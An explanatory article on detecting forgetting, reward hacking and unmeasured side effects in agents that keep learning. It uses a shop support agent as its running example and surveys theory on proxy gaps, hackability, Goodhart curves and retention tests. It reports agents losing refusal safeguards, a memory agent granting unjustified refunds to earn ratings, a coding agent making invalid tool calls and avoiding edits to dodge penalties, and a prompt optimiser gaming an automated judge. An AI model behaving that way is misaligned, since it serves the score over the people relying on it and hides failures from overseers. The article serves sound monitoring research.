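# Early Warning of Forgetting, Reward Hacking and Other Harms in Agents That Learn Online

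## What can go wrong while an agent keeps learning?

An online learning agent is a computer system that acts, receives a score for its actions, and keeps changing itself in response. It may change its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour, or a store of notes that it consults later. It may learn while developers are still training it or after they have deployed it. In both cases, developers mostly track its progress through an average, such as the mean score per day. While that average holds steady or rises, the agent can lose a safeguard, learn to score well without doing the job, or damage something that nobody scores. Research on early warning looks for measurements that would reveal such a failure while it is still small. The evidence comes from small simulated agents, language models (networks trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it)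 and a handful of deployed products, and a finding from one of these settings may not apply to another.

### A support agent and its stars

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, built on a language model, that answers questions about parcels and can issue refunds. After each conversation, the customer rates the agent from one to five stars. Every night the shop's engineers adjust the model to make behaviour that earned five stars more likely and behaviour that earned one star less likely.

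In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, one such conversation is an *episode* and the stars are the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that uses the information available to it (the messages so far, the order record) to assign a probability to each action it might take next, such as asking for a photo, sending a refund or fetching a human colleague. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write this as $\pi: S \to \Delta(A)$, where $S$ is the set of situations as the agent represents them, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Delta(A)$ is the set of probability distributions over $A$. The nightly adjustment is an *update*. The saved copy of the agent after an update is a *checkpoint*, and a shop that has kept Tuesday's checkpoint can go back to it on Thursday.

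*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes the learning loop as $\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$. Here $\theta_i$ is everything about the agent that can change, including its weights, memory, tools and workflow. $\tau_i$ is the record of what happened in task $i$, $r_i$ is the feedback, and $f$ is the procedure that makes the update. The shop's goals enter this equation only through $r_i$, which is a star rating.

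The shop wants the agent to find lost parcels, refuse fraudulent requests, follow the law and the shop's own rules, and keep customers' data private. This is the *true objective*, which the shop can measure only in part, perhaps by having someone read fifty conversations a week or by checking a fraud report that arrives two months late. The stars are a *proxy reward*, the score used to train the agent. Their mean over all customers in a day is the *aggregate reward*, which the manager sees on a dashboard. To measure how far the proxy has diverged from the true objective, experimenters use a *gold score*, a more trustworthy measure that they keep out of the training and treat as a stand-in for that objective.

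### Where the learning happens in 2026

Developers train every large model by updating its weights, and for agents that increasingly means reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. The learning usually stops after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that companies freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix" and find it throughout the field's history, from backgammon programs to AlphaGo. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* still included the complaint that laboratories were throwing away their most valuable data, the records of their models' work.

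Some deployed systems do keep learning, some of them big. Since 2021, Lyft has matched drivers to riders with an algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does the same with Tab, its code-completion model. According to Behdin and colleagues, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and is updated on a cycle of two hours or less. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the closest thing to the imaginary shop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company releases a checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Smaller firms can now buy something similar. A startup called Trajectory retrains open models on its customers' feedback, weekly according to MediaPost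 in June 2026, with hourly updates as the goal. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* lists Decagon, a maker of customer-service agents, among the startup's clients.

An agent that learns by writing to a text memory keeps the same weights. It saves notes and reads them back before a later task, so a shop assistant whose notes contain the line "refunds get five stars" may behave differently tomorrow. This kind of learning is already an ordinary product feature. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's public beta, which stores memories as files, logs which session wrote what, and allows changes to be rolled back. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and rewrites the memory between them, either automatically or after a human has looked at the changes. One customer, Rakuten,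 credits the memory feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors. That figure may well be right, but it could be just as high if the agent had dropped a rarely needed safeguard.

The distinction between learning through notes and learning through weights may not last. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that two Google researchers published in October 2026, with a "sleep" phase that moves what a model picked up in use into its long-term weights. So far no product uses it.

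### Forgetting, hacking and harm off the books

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an earlier ability or safeguard because the agent learned something else. A neural network's abilities share weights, so an update that improves one can overwrite another. Suppose the shop's agent used to check who was asking before it changed a delivery address, but no longer does after three months of training on conversations about late parcels. Hardly any of the rated conversations involved a thief, so losing the check barely lowered the agent's star ratings.

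Shao and colleagues found that SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, lost safe behaviour after training on tasks aimed at its own recent failures. Before that training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked the links. They saw a related loss in a coding agent that wrote itself strategy notes over three rounds of work. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them. Its weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should bring the refusals back. Changes to weights are harder to undo without a saved checkpoint.

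*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward by means that don't serve the true objective. Where a gold score exists, researchers can measure a *hack rate*, the share of outputs that score well on the proxy but fail the gold score. Two cases come from Composer, a deployed system. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which the model's tool call (such as a request to read a file or run a command) was invalid. Invalid calls were therefore never penalized, and the model learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, the model began asking more clarifying questions and making fewer edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalized for asking a question instead of making a risky edit.

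In the shop, this failure would involve refunds. Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent with a text memory through 100 rounds of customers and checked it on ten test queries every ten rounds. The agent stayed safe until round 60, and then its safety collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The measurement is coarse, since each query moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and the customers were simulated. But they also gave leading 2025 models hand-written histories of this kind. In more than 60% of cases, the models took the action that had worked before even though it went against the interests of the user or the business, which they never did without the histories.

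Later papers study the same pattern. *ANCHOR* (2026) defines it as the reuse of shortcuts that accompanied task success or user satisfaction in the past, even though those signals often differ from what the people involved need. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory failures, includes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to parcels the customer signed for. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper from Airbnb, describes a real support system that learns from its own conversations.

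An agent can also cause harms that its reward doesn't measure. A *side effect* is a change to the world that is neither rewarded nor penalised. For example, the shop's agent might start blaming the courier for every late parcel, and drivers might lose their bonuses. This wouldn't affect the reward, because drivers don't rate chats. Behdin and colleagues mention a recommendation system that changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that built a tool for finding names and phone numbers in customer data and later reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients, but this didn't count against task success.

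One incident can belong to more than one of these kinds. If the address check vanished because customers found it annoying and gave fewer stars, the reward caused the loss, so this is reward hacking that also removed a safeguard. The kinds differ in whether the bad behaviour increases the reward. In reward hacking it does, so further training will tend to strengthen it. In plain forgetting and side effects it may not affect the reward, and then there is no particular reason for the aggregate to rise or fall.

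### What a warning would have to do

The open problem is to find a measurement that changes before serious harm, early enough for someone to act, with few false alarms. This is hard because nobody can measure the true objective continuously. A shop that could score every conversation on what it really cared about would watch that score instead, and would probably train on it.

Some vocabulary makes the rest precise. The *onset* of a failure is the first point at which it meets a stated threshold, for instance when 2% of conversations end in a refund that breaks the rules. An *early indicator* is a measurement that changes before onset and helps to predict it. It could come from a *retention test*, a fixed set of old tasks or safety cases that engineers rerun as the agent learns. It could also be a training statistic such as *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution,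 here the updated policy, has moved from another, here last week's. If the underlying change starts at time $t_0$, the alarm sounds at $t_a$ and onset comes at $t_f$, then

$$\text{detection delay} = t_a - t_0, \qquad \text{lead time} = t_f - t_a.$$

Suppose the refund habit starts on Monday, the alarm sounds on Wednesday and the 2% threshold is crossed on Friday. The detection delay and the lead time are both two days. That is enough time if restoring an old checkpoint takes an afternoon, but if the response has to wait for a committee that meets on Mondays, the warning is useless even though the indicator worked well.

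False alarms limit how sensitive an indicator can be, because engineers learn to ignore a test that raises them too often. A nightly test with a 1% false alarm rate will raise three or four false alarms a year, which a team can tolerate. The same test run on a new checkpoint every five hours will raise about seventeen a year, and each additional test will add more.

Finding a failure afterwards is different from predicting it, and easier. Shao and colleagues traced the collapse at round 60 to a single refund, but they did so from the logs, knowing what they were looking for, and the unsafe rate they had been tracking did not signal the collapse beforehand. Composer's clarifying questions fall somewhere in between. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward before it went further. But the falling edit rate was the failure itself, already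 under way, so this was prompt detection. An early indicator would have changed while the edit rate still looked normal. Jackson and colleagues also state no threshold for onset, so nobody can work out a lead time from their account.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this problem part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. In *Learning Theory*, AISI notes that models increasingly choose their own training data, so reward hacking can reinforce itself, and it asks for online tests that detect such a loop "faster than human oversight can respond". It also asks how quickly models forget safety constraints as developers continue training them, and whether mathematics can put an upper limit on that rate. Such a limit would tell the shop how many updates it could safely make between retention tests.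 Finally, AISI asks for ways to monitor learning after pre-training (the long first phase, on text) that would warn of a phase change, meaning an abrupt shift in what the model does.

Agents can fail gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues tested models every ten steps through 200 steps of self-training, safety declined gradually, which leaves a trend to monitor. Their refund agent showed no change at first and then failed suddenly.

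AISI lists all three requests among questions on which it knew of no prior work. It treats as better established a related idea, quick probes that flag a policy that has found a way to raise its learned reward while lowering some independently measured benefit. One suggestion is to train two reward models, networks that predict the score a human would give, on separate sets of features. The shop could train one on the wording of its chats and the other on its order records. A real improvement should raise the scores from both. A trick that exploits a blind spot in one model should make the two push the agent's training in different directions, and AISI asks whether a sudden divergence like this would predict reward hacking before it happens.

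## Why can a rising average reward hide a growing failure?

The shop's mean star rating can climb for months while the agent gets worse at something important. The ratings may be fair, but the failures too rare to pull down the mean. Or the ratings may be mistaken, because the agent has learned to produce whatever customers overrate. An engineer can find rare failures by sorting the ratings the shop already has. Mistaken ratings are harder to deal with, because the shop's records may contain no evidence of the mistake.

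### Fair scores, averaged

Suppose that every conversation gets a fair score between 0 and 1. If $p_i$ is the share of conversations that belong to task type $i$, and $J_i$ is the agent's mean score on that type, the aggregate reward is

$$J = \sum_i p_i J_i.$$

Let 95% of conversations be routine questions about parcels and 5% be requests to change a delivery address, where the agent has to check who is asking. Three months of nightly updates change the scores like this:

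| Task type | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 95% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Address changes | 5% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average | 100% | 0.805 | 0.8275 |

The routine questions add 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the average and the address changes subtract 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so the dashboard shows an improvement. The average would rise even if the agent failed every address change, since 0.95 × 0.85 is 0.8075, which is still above the starting average of 0.805. The average weights each type by how often it comes up, which has little to do with how much harm a failure does. A clumsy answer about a late parcel makes the customer send another message, while a bad address change can send somebody's laptop to a thief. If the manager gave the two types equal weight, the average would drop from 0.85 to 0.625.

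Training also uses the frequency weights. An update with these two effects increases the quantity the algorithm is designed to increase, so nothing in the procedure counteracts it.

A change in the mix of tasks can even hide a decline on every type of task. Suppose the agent's average reward fell slightly on both types, to 0.79 and 0.89, while address changes grew from 5% to 30% of its work. The overall average would still rise, to 0.82.

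Because the scores are fair, the remedy is to look at each $J_i$ separately, but this only works for types that somebody thought to separate. A failure confined to address changes requested in Welsh would also be hidden by the address-change average. A type that makes up 5% of the work also supplies few conversations a night, so its mean varies a lot from night to night.

### A score with an exploitable error

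Now suppose the scores aren't fair. Write the proxy reward for an output $y$ as

$$\hat R(y) = R(y) + e(y),$$

where $R$ is the true value and $e$ is the error. Training increases the mean of the sum, and a gain in $e$ counts for as much as an equal gain in $R$. The proxy therefore rises whenever the error grows by more than the true value falls.

The error $e$ is harmless when it is the same constant for every output, because the proxy then ranks outputs exactly as the true reward would (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). For example, if a shop's customers all give half a star too many, the order of the ratings doesn't change. Errors cause trouble when they are large for particular outputs that the agent can learn to produce.

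*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A system can give one of three replies to a prompt, and its reward is 0.6 times the reply's true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as flattery.

| Reply | Initial probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
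| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the mean reward is 0.55 and the mean quality is 0.74. Reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the system's ordinary replies, so an engineer who validated the reward on a sample of them would probably approve it. But reply C has the highest reward, so a system that fully maximises reward will always give C. The mean reward then rises to 0.64, while the mean quality falls to 0.40. If the system changed gradually, quality would first rise as it replaced B with A, and fall only later as it shifted to C.

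That early improvement depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi compares two proxies over five possible outputs, calculating the effect of optimisation exactly instead of training a model. One proxy overrates two outputs that the starting system hardly ever produces. As optimisation strengthens, mean true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while the proxy keeps rising. Experimenters have measured curves of this shape in language models, using gold scores. The other proxy overrates an output that the starting system already produces half the time, and true reward falls from the start.

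Sometimes the measured reward rises while true performance doesn't change at all. Wahi also describes a production system in which an automatic procedure rewrote a model's instructions to raise its scores from an automated judge. The pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions included vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision at identifying defects, which the procedure was meant to improve, did not change.

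*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a theoretical result on when optimising a proxy does harm. Whether it does harm depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how often very large errors occur relative to very large true values. As that tail gets heavier, pushing for ever higher proxy scores first stops helping and then starts to reduce the true value. This makes a reward hard to validate, because a modest sample contains few of the extreme cases that determine whether optimisation does harm.

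### Measuring the gap

For a policy $\pi$, let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the mean proxy reward and $J(\pi)$ the mean true reward. Wahi defines the *signed proxy gap* as

$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

In the three-reply example, the gap rises from −0.19 before training to +0.24 at the end. Some authors use the opposite sign. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) subtracts the proxy from the true reward, so its gap becomes more negative as hacking gets worse.

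The gap depends on the units of the two measures. If the mean rating is 4.6 stars and the agent handles 80% of cases correctly, the difference of 3.8 is meaningless. A team that tracked only the change in the gap since the start, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, would also miss an exploit that was there from the beginning. Wahi's second proxy, for example, has a gap of 0.44 before any optimisation. Wahi advises reporting $J$ and $\hat J$ separately whatever else a team computes. One good reason to do so is that the gap also widens when both are improving but the proxy improves faster.

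*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models trained for legal reasoning, deals with the units by rescaling:

$$RG_t = [\bar r_p(t) - \bar r_p(0)] - \alpha\,[\bar r_t(t) - \bar r_t(0)].$$

$\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are smoothed proxy and true rewards, and $\alpha$ is the number of units of proxy reward that accompanied each unit of true reward during the first 10% of training. $RG_t$ stays at zero if the rewards keep that ratio, and grows when the agent gains proxy reward without the matching true reward. The method assumes that the agent was not yet exploiting the proxy during that first 10%. If it was, $\alpha$ would be inflated, and later exploitation at the same rate would look normal. Like the plain gap, $RG_t$ needs a running measurement of the true reward, which the shop doesn't have.

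### Why the reward record can't settle the question

No analysis of the ratings alone can show whether an agent's refunds are justified. Suppose the agents in two shops both start approving more refunds for parcels that customers report missing, and the conversations, refunds and star ratings are identical in both shops. In one shop the parcels are missing, while in the other the customers have their parcels and have learned that the agent will pay anyway.

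Let $D$ be everything that a detector receives as input, here the conversations, refunds and stars, and let $a(D)$ be the probability that it raises an alarm on that record. If both shops generate records with the same probabilities, $P_1(D) = P_2(D)$ for every $D$, then

$$P_1(\text{alarm}) = \sum_D P_1(D)\,a(D) = \sum_D P_2(D)\,a(D) = P_2(\text{alarm}).$$

A detector tuned to raise a false alarm in 1% of honest shops will also catch the fraud only 1% of the time. A bigger model or a longer record of the same kind does not change this, because the argument holds for any function $a$.

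Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show how to build such a pair from any world modelled as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the reward that the agent observes. In the partner world, the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$, which undoes the flip before applying the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a higher total in one world means a lower total in the other.

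From this they prove a "no free lunch" theorem. *Regret* is an agent's shortfall against one that knows which world it is in. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. They illustrate this with a household robot that gets maximum reward for standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell from its rewards whether the cake reward is the faulty one.

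The argument applies only when the records are the same. Exploitation often shows up in the records, for example as a sudden jump in refunds. But treating the jump as a sign of exploitation assumes that neither an honest improvement nor a week of courier problems would have caused it, and that assumption doesn't come from the reward data.

An outside measurement, such as the courier's delivery photographs, would distinguish the two shops immediately because it doesn't depend on the agent's ratings. Assumptions can help too, though Everitt and colleagues found that some natural ones aren't enough. They assumed that the designers could guarantee that certain states were free of corruption, and that at most $q$ of the remaining $n$ states were corrupt. They still constructed worlds where two idealised agents had a long-run average regret of $1 - 1/n$, close to the maximum. One of those agents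 tried to maximise true reward and used the observed reward only as evidence about it.

In that setting, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it has no independent way to check the reward it sees in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered feedback about one state that arrives while the agent is in another. The agent can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if it can reach every state and if, for each state, it gets reports from at least one state guaranteed not to be corrupt or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. With at most two corrupt sources, for example, at least three of five reports on the same state are correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. In the shop, this would mean having several people review a refund, each using different records. But the vote is only guaranteed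 to be right if no more than $q$ sources are corrupt. Wahi points out that a panel of automated judges can share a bias towards long answers, in which case their agreement is very little evidence that they are right.

A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose only that the error $e$ stays within a range of width $M$, and that engineers can measure $d$, the average KL divergence of the current policy from the original one. Wahi derives from a standard inequality that

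$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

If both rewards run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change in the gap to 0.2. To guarantee a change below 0.05, the shop would have to keep the divergence below 0.00125, which leaves little room for learning. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the change. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with a divergence of 0.013 has a gap of 0.40, while one with a divergence of 0.280 has a gap of 0.15 because it had moved away from the overrated output.

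### How often is a proxy safe to optimise?

Perhaps a designer could choose a proxy so well that none of this mattered. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how good it would have to be. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of possible policies, if that set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

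$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can clean a room on only some days, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic on half of all days and nothing else earns 0.5 on the proxy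 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day earns 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

Their main theorem generalises this. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. Then any two unhackable rewards are either *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The abstract mentions only the trivial case.

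The reason is geometric. List how often, in expectation, a policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. Call this list $\eta^\pi$. The mean reward is then a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta^\pi(s,a),$$

and so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step moves forward along one and backward along the other. An open set of policies has room for that step.

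Excluding bad policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the same conclusion holds for policies whose proxy score is within any fixed distance of the best, and for nearly deterministic policies. Only restricting the choice to a finite set of policies helps much, because there is then a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the lists $\eta^\pi$ not all lie on one straight line.

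It is unclear how far this applies to a language model. A model can receive vastly more contexts than it has weights, so the set of policies it can represent may well contain no open set in the theorem's sense. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that permits an unhackable proxy and another that doesn't.

A hackable proxy need not end up hacked. The paper's definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even if it involves a brilliant policy that the proxy undervalues and training would never find. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The theorem therefore gives a reason to monitor nearly every proxy, but the shop can't use it to predict whether or when its agent will go wrong.

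*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and proposes a definition in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The three-reply example meets this definition because the correlation is 0.88 and quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40. This definition seems closer to what the shop needs, because last week's checkpoint is a natural reference policy, but the shop still has to estimate the true reward of both policies.

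A similar reversal can happen when the reward is correct but the training environment is inaccurate. An agent trained on simulated customers may improve in the simulation and get worse with real ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that these reversals are also close to unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that even limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not always prevent them.

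### Goodhart's law as geometry

True performance often improves before it declines. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually summarised as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern using the same lists $\eta^\pi$. In a finite Markov decision process, the lists that some policy can achieve fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. Optimising the proxy means moving through this solid in the proxy's direction until reaching a face, then sliding along that face.

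The shop's agent can illustrate this in two dimensions. Suppose it can work all 60 minutes of each hour, and a successful search for a parcel takes two minutes and a refund takes one. Customers reward both equally, but the shop values only the searches. The agent starts with 10 searches and 10 refunds an hour, which leaves half its time free. Training increases both until the agent has no free time, at 20 searches and 20 refunds. After that, it can please more customers only by replacing each search with two refunds, and it continues until it does 60 refunds an hour and no searches. Over these three stages, its proxy reward rises from 20 to 40 to 60, while its true reward rises from 10 to 20 and then falls to 0.

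If the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the solid, the first part of its path always improves the true reward. The true reward can start to fall when the path hits a face of the solid and bends. A harmful bend is less likely when the angle between the rewards is small, but becomes more likely with more optimisation.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small simulated worlds (grids, trees and randomly generated environments of up to 512 states). They generated pairs of random rewards and used mixtures of the two as proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for a deployed agent.

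They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Let $R_1$ be the proxy and $\theta$ an upper limit on the angle between it and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $M$ removes the part of the reward that doesn't affect how policies rank. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed.) In the shop, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.45 along the limit. The true angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1.0 and the rule stops the agent at 20 searches and 20 refunds, before the true reward drops.

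The rule prevented the decline in all of their experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as *any* possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ would begin to fall, even if that isn't the actual one. If the shop in fact valued a refund at 0.8 of a search, stopping at that point would leave it with 36 units of value an hour instead of 48.

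*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar case for restraint, based on how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, maximising the proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. But under a mild condition, even a little information lets an agent of suitably limited capability do better than the status quo.

To use the stopping rule, engineers have to know $\eta^\pi$ and $\theta$. They can estimate $\eta^\pi$ by running the agent many times, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may be expensive and noisy, and an agent that holds open-ended conversations has an enormous number of states to cover. The angle $\theta$ is the bigger obstacle. If the shop had wrongly believed it to be at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37, the rule wouldn't have triggered, and the agent would have ended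 up only giving refunds. Engineers can't rely on shrinking gains in the proxy instead, because gains also shrink when an agent nears its best performance without exploiting the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which the shop could get by paying people to score a sample of conversations. The shop would have to repeat this, because the theorem assumes that both rewards stay fixed, and the true value of a five-star conversation will change once customers discover that the agent refunds parcels they already have.

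## How does an agent forget what its reward rarely tests?

The rising average explains why nobody noticed the shop's agent getting worse at checking who was asking for an address change, but not why the skill disappeared. Customers weren't punishing the check, and the engineers never tried to remove it.

### Interference and missing practice

A neural network uses the same weights, $\theta$, for everything it does. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the agent's *loss* on address changes (a number that falls as behaviour improves) and $L_{\text{new}}$ its loss on parcel questions. An update on parcel questions takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that reduces $L_{\text{new}}$ fastest, which is opposite to the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. To a first approximation, the old loss then changes by

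$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the same weight changes help with both tasks, the product of the gradients is positive and practice on parcels also improves address changes. If the product is negative, each parcel update makes the agent slightly worse at address changes. For example, parcel conversations might teach the agent to act immediately on whatever the customer types, which is a bad habit when the customer types a new address.

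Training on address changes would undo the damage, but if only one conversation in 10,000 involves a thief, the correction is tiny.

In reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour also determines what it practises. Suppose that in some situation it takes a dangerous action with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number computed from the weights. The action costs a penalty $P$ and all other actions earn zero. The expected reward is $-Pq$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is

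$$\frac{d(-Pq)}{dz} = -P\,q(1-q).$$

This slope is the average pressure that keeps the action rare. Its size is $0.09P$ when $q$ is 0.1, but only about $10^{-9}P$ when $q$ is $10^{-9}$. The penalty hasn't changed, but the agent almost never incurs it. Updates from the rest of the task can therefore push $z$ back up against almost no opposing pressure, until the agent takes the dangerous action again and relearns. The problem gets worse if the agent learns to avoid the whole situation, because then it also stops practising the safe action there.

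### The Pong player that kept relearning

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) observed this cycle in a small agent learning the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a human watched the game, blocked every such move and penalized the agent for trying. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over the blocking and prevented every catastrophe, while the researchers could still count the agent's attempts.

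A comparison agent had the same start but was later only penalised, not blocked. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, so entering the forbidden zone was never worthwhile. Its catastrophes became rare, but the rate seemed to level off above zero. The blocked agent also kept trying to enter the zone, about once in 100 episodes.

Besides forgetting, chance was a possible explanation. The agent picked its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, so it would sometimes take an unlikely one. To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues switched off the learning, the randomness, or both.

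| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Always the most probable | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Off | Random | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Always the most probable | 0 (0) |

The attempts became more frequent when the agent stopped choosing at random but kept learning. Switching off the learning reduced them by three quarters, or to zero when the agent also stopped choosing at random. This points strongly to forgetting, though the result depends somewhat on when the learning was switched off, because the agent keeps the probabilities it had at that moment.

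Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its learned avoidance of catastrophic actions was unstable, and its probability of taking one varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. It was also getting far less practice at avoiding them, because catastrophic attempts fell from about one in 166 observations early in training to about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames.

This was a small network from 2017, trained from scratch, with an artificial catastrophe, so the numbers don't carry over to a language model. But the Pong agent relearned because every lapse brought a penalty, and the shop's agent is worse off in that respect because its lapses can be rewarded. If it sends a laptop to a thief's address, for example, the thief will probably give it a five-star rating.

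### What a retention test has to contain

The standard measure of forgetting compares an agent's present score on an old task with its best past score. If $a_{k,j}$ is the score on task $j$ at checkpoint $k$, then

$$F_{k,j} = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}.$$

Suppose the agent passed 90% of the address-change cases at launch, 95% a month later and 60% today. Measured from its best score, it has forgotten 35 percentage points. Some researchers subtract today's score from the launch score instead, which gives 30 points but misses any skill the agent gained after launch and then lost.

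Luck can inflate the best past score. If an agent passes each of 50 cases with a probability of 90% and never changes, the best of 30 nightly scores will average about 97.5%. The shop would then measure seven or eight points of forgetting when there was none. It can avoid this by testing the best-scoring checkpoint again and using the second score as the baseline.

To use the measure, the shop needs a score from before the loss, so it has to start testing before it starts training. It also has to keep the cases and the scoring fixed, because changing them can lower the score even when the agent has forgotten nothing. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a web-browsing agent with no memory, which learned nothing and so couldn't forget anything. In two of the task sequences, its success rate still fell from around 75% to below 40% after about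 150 tasks, because the later tasks were harder.

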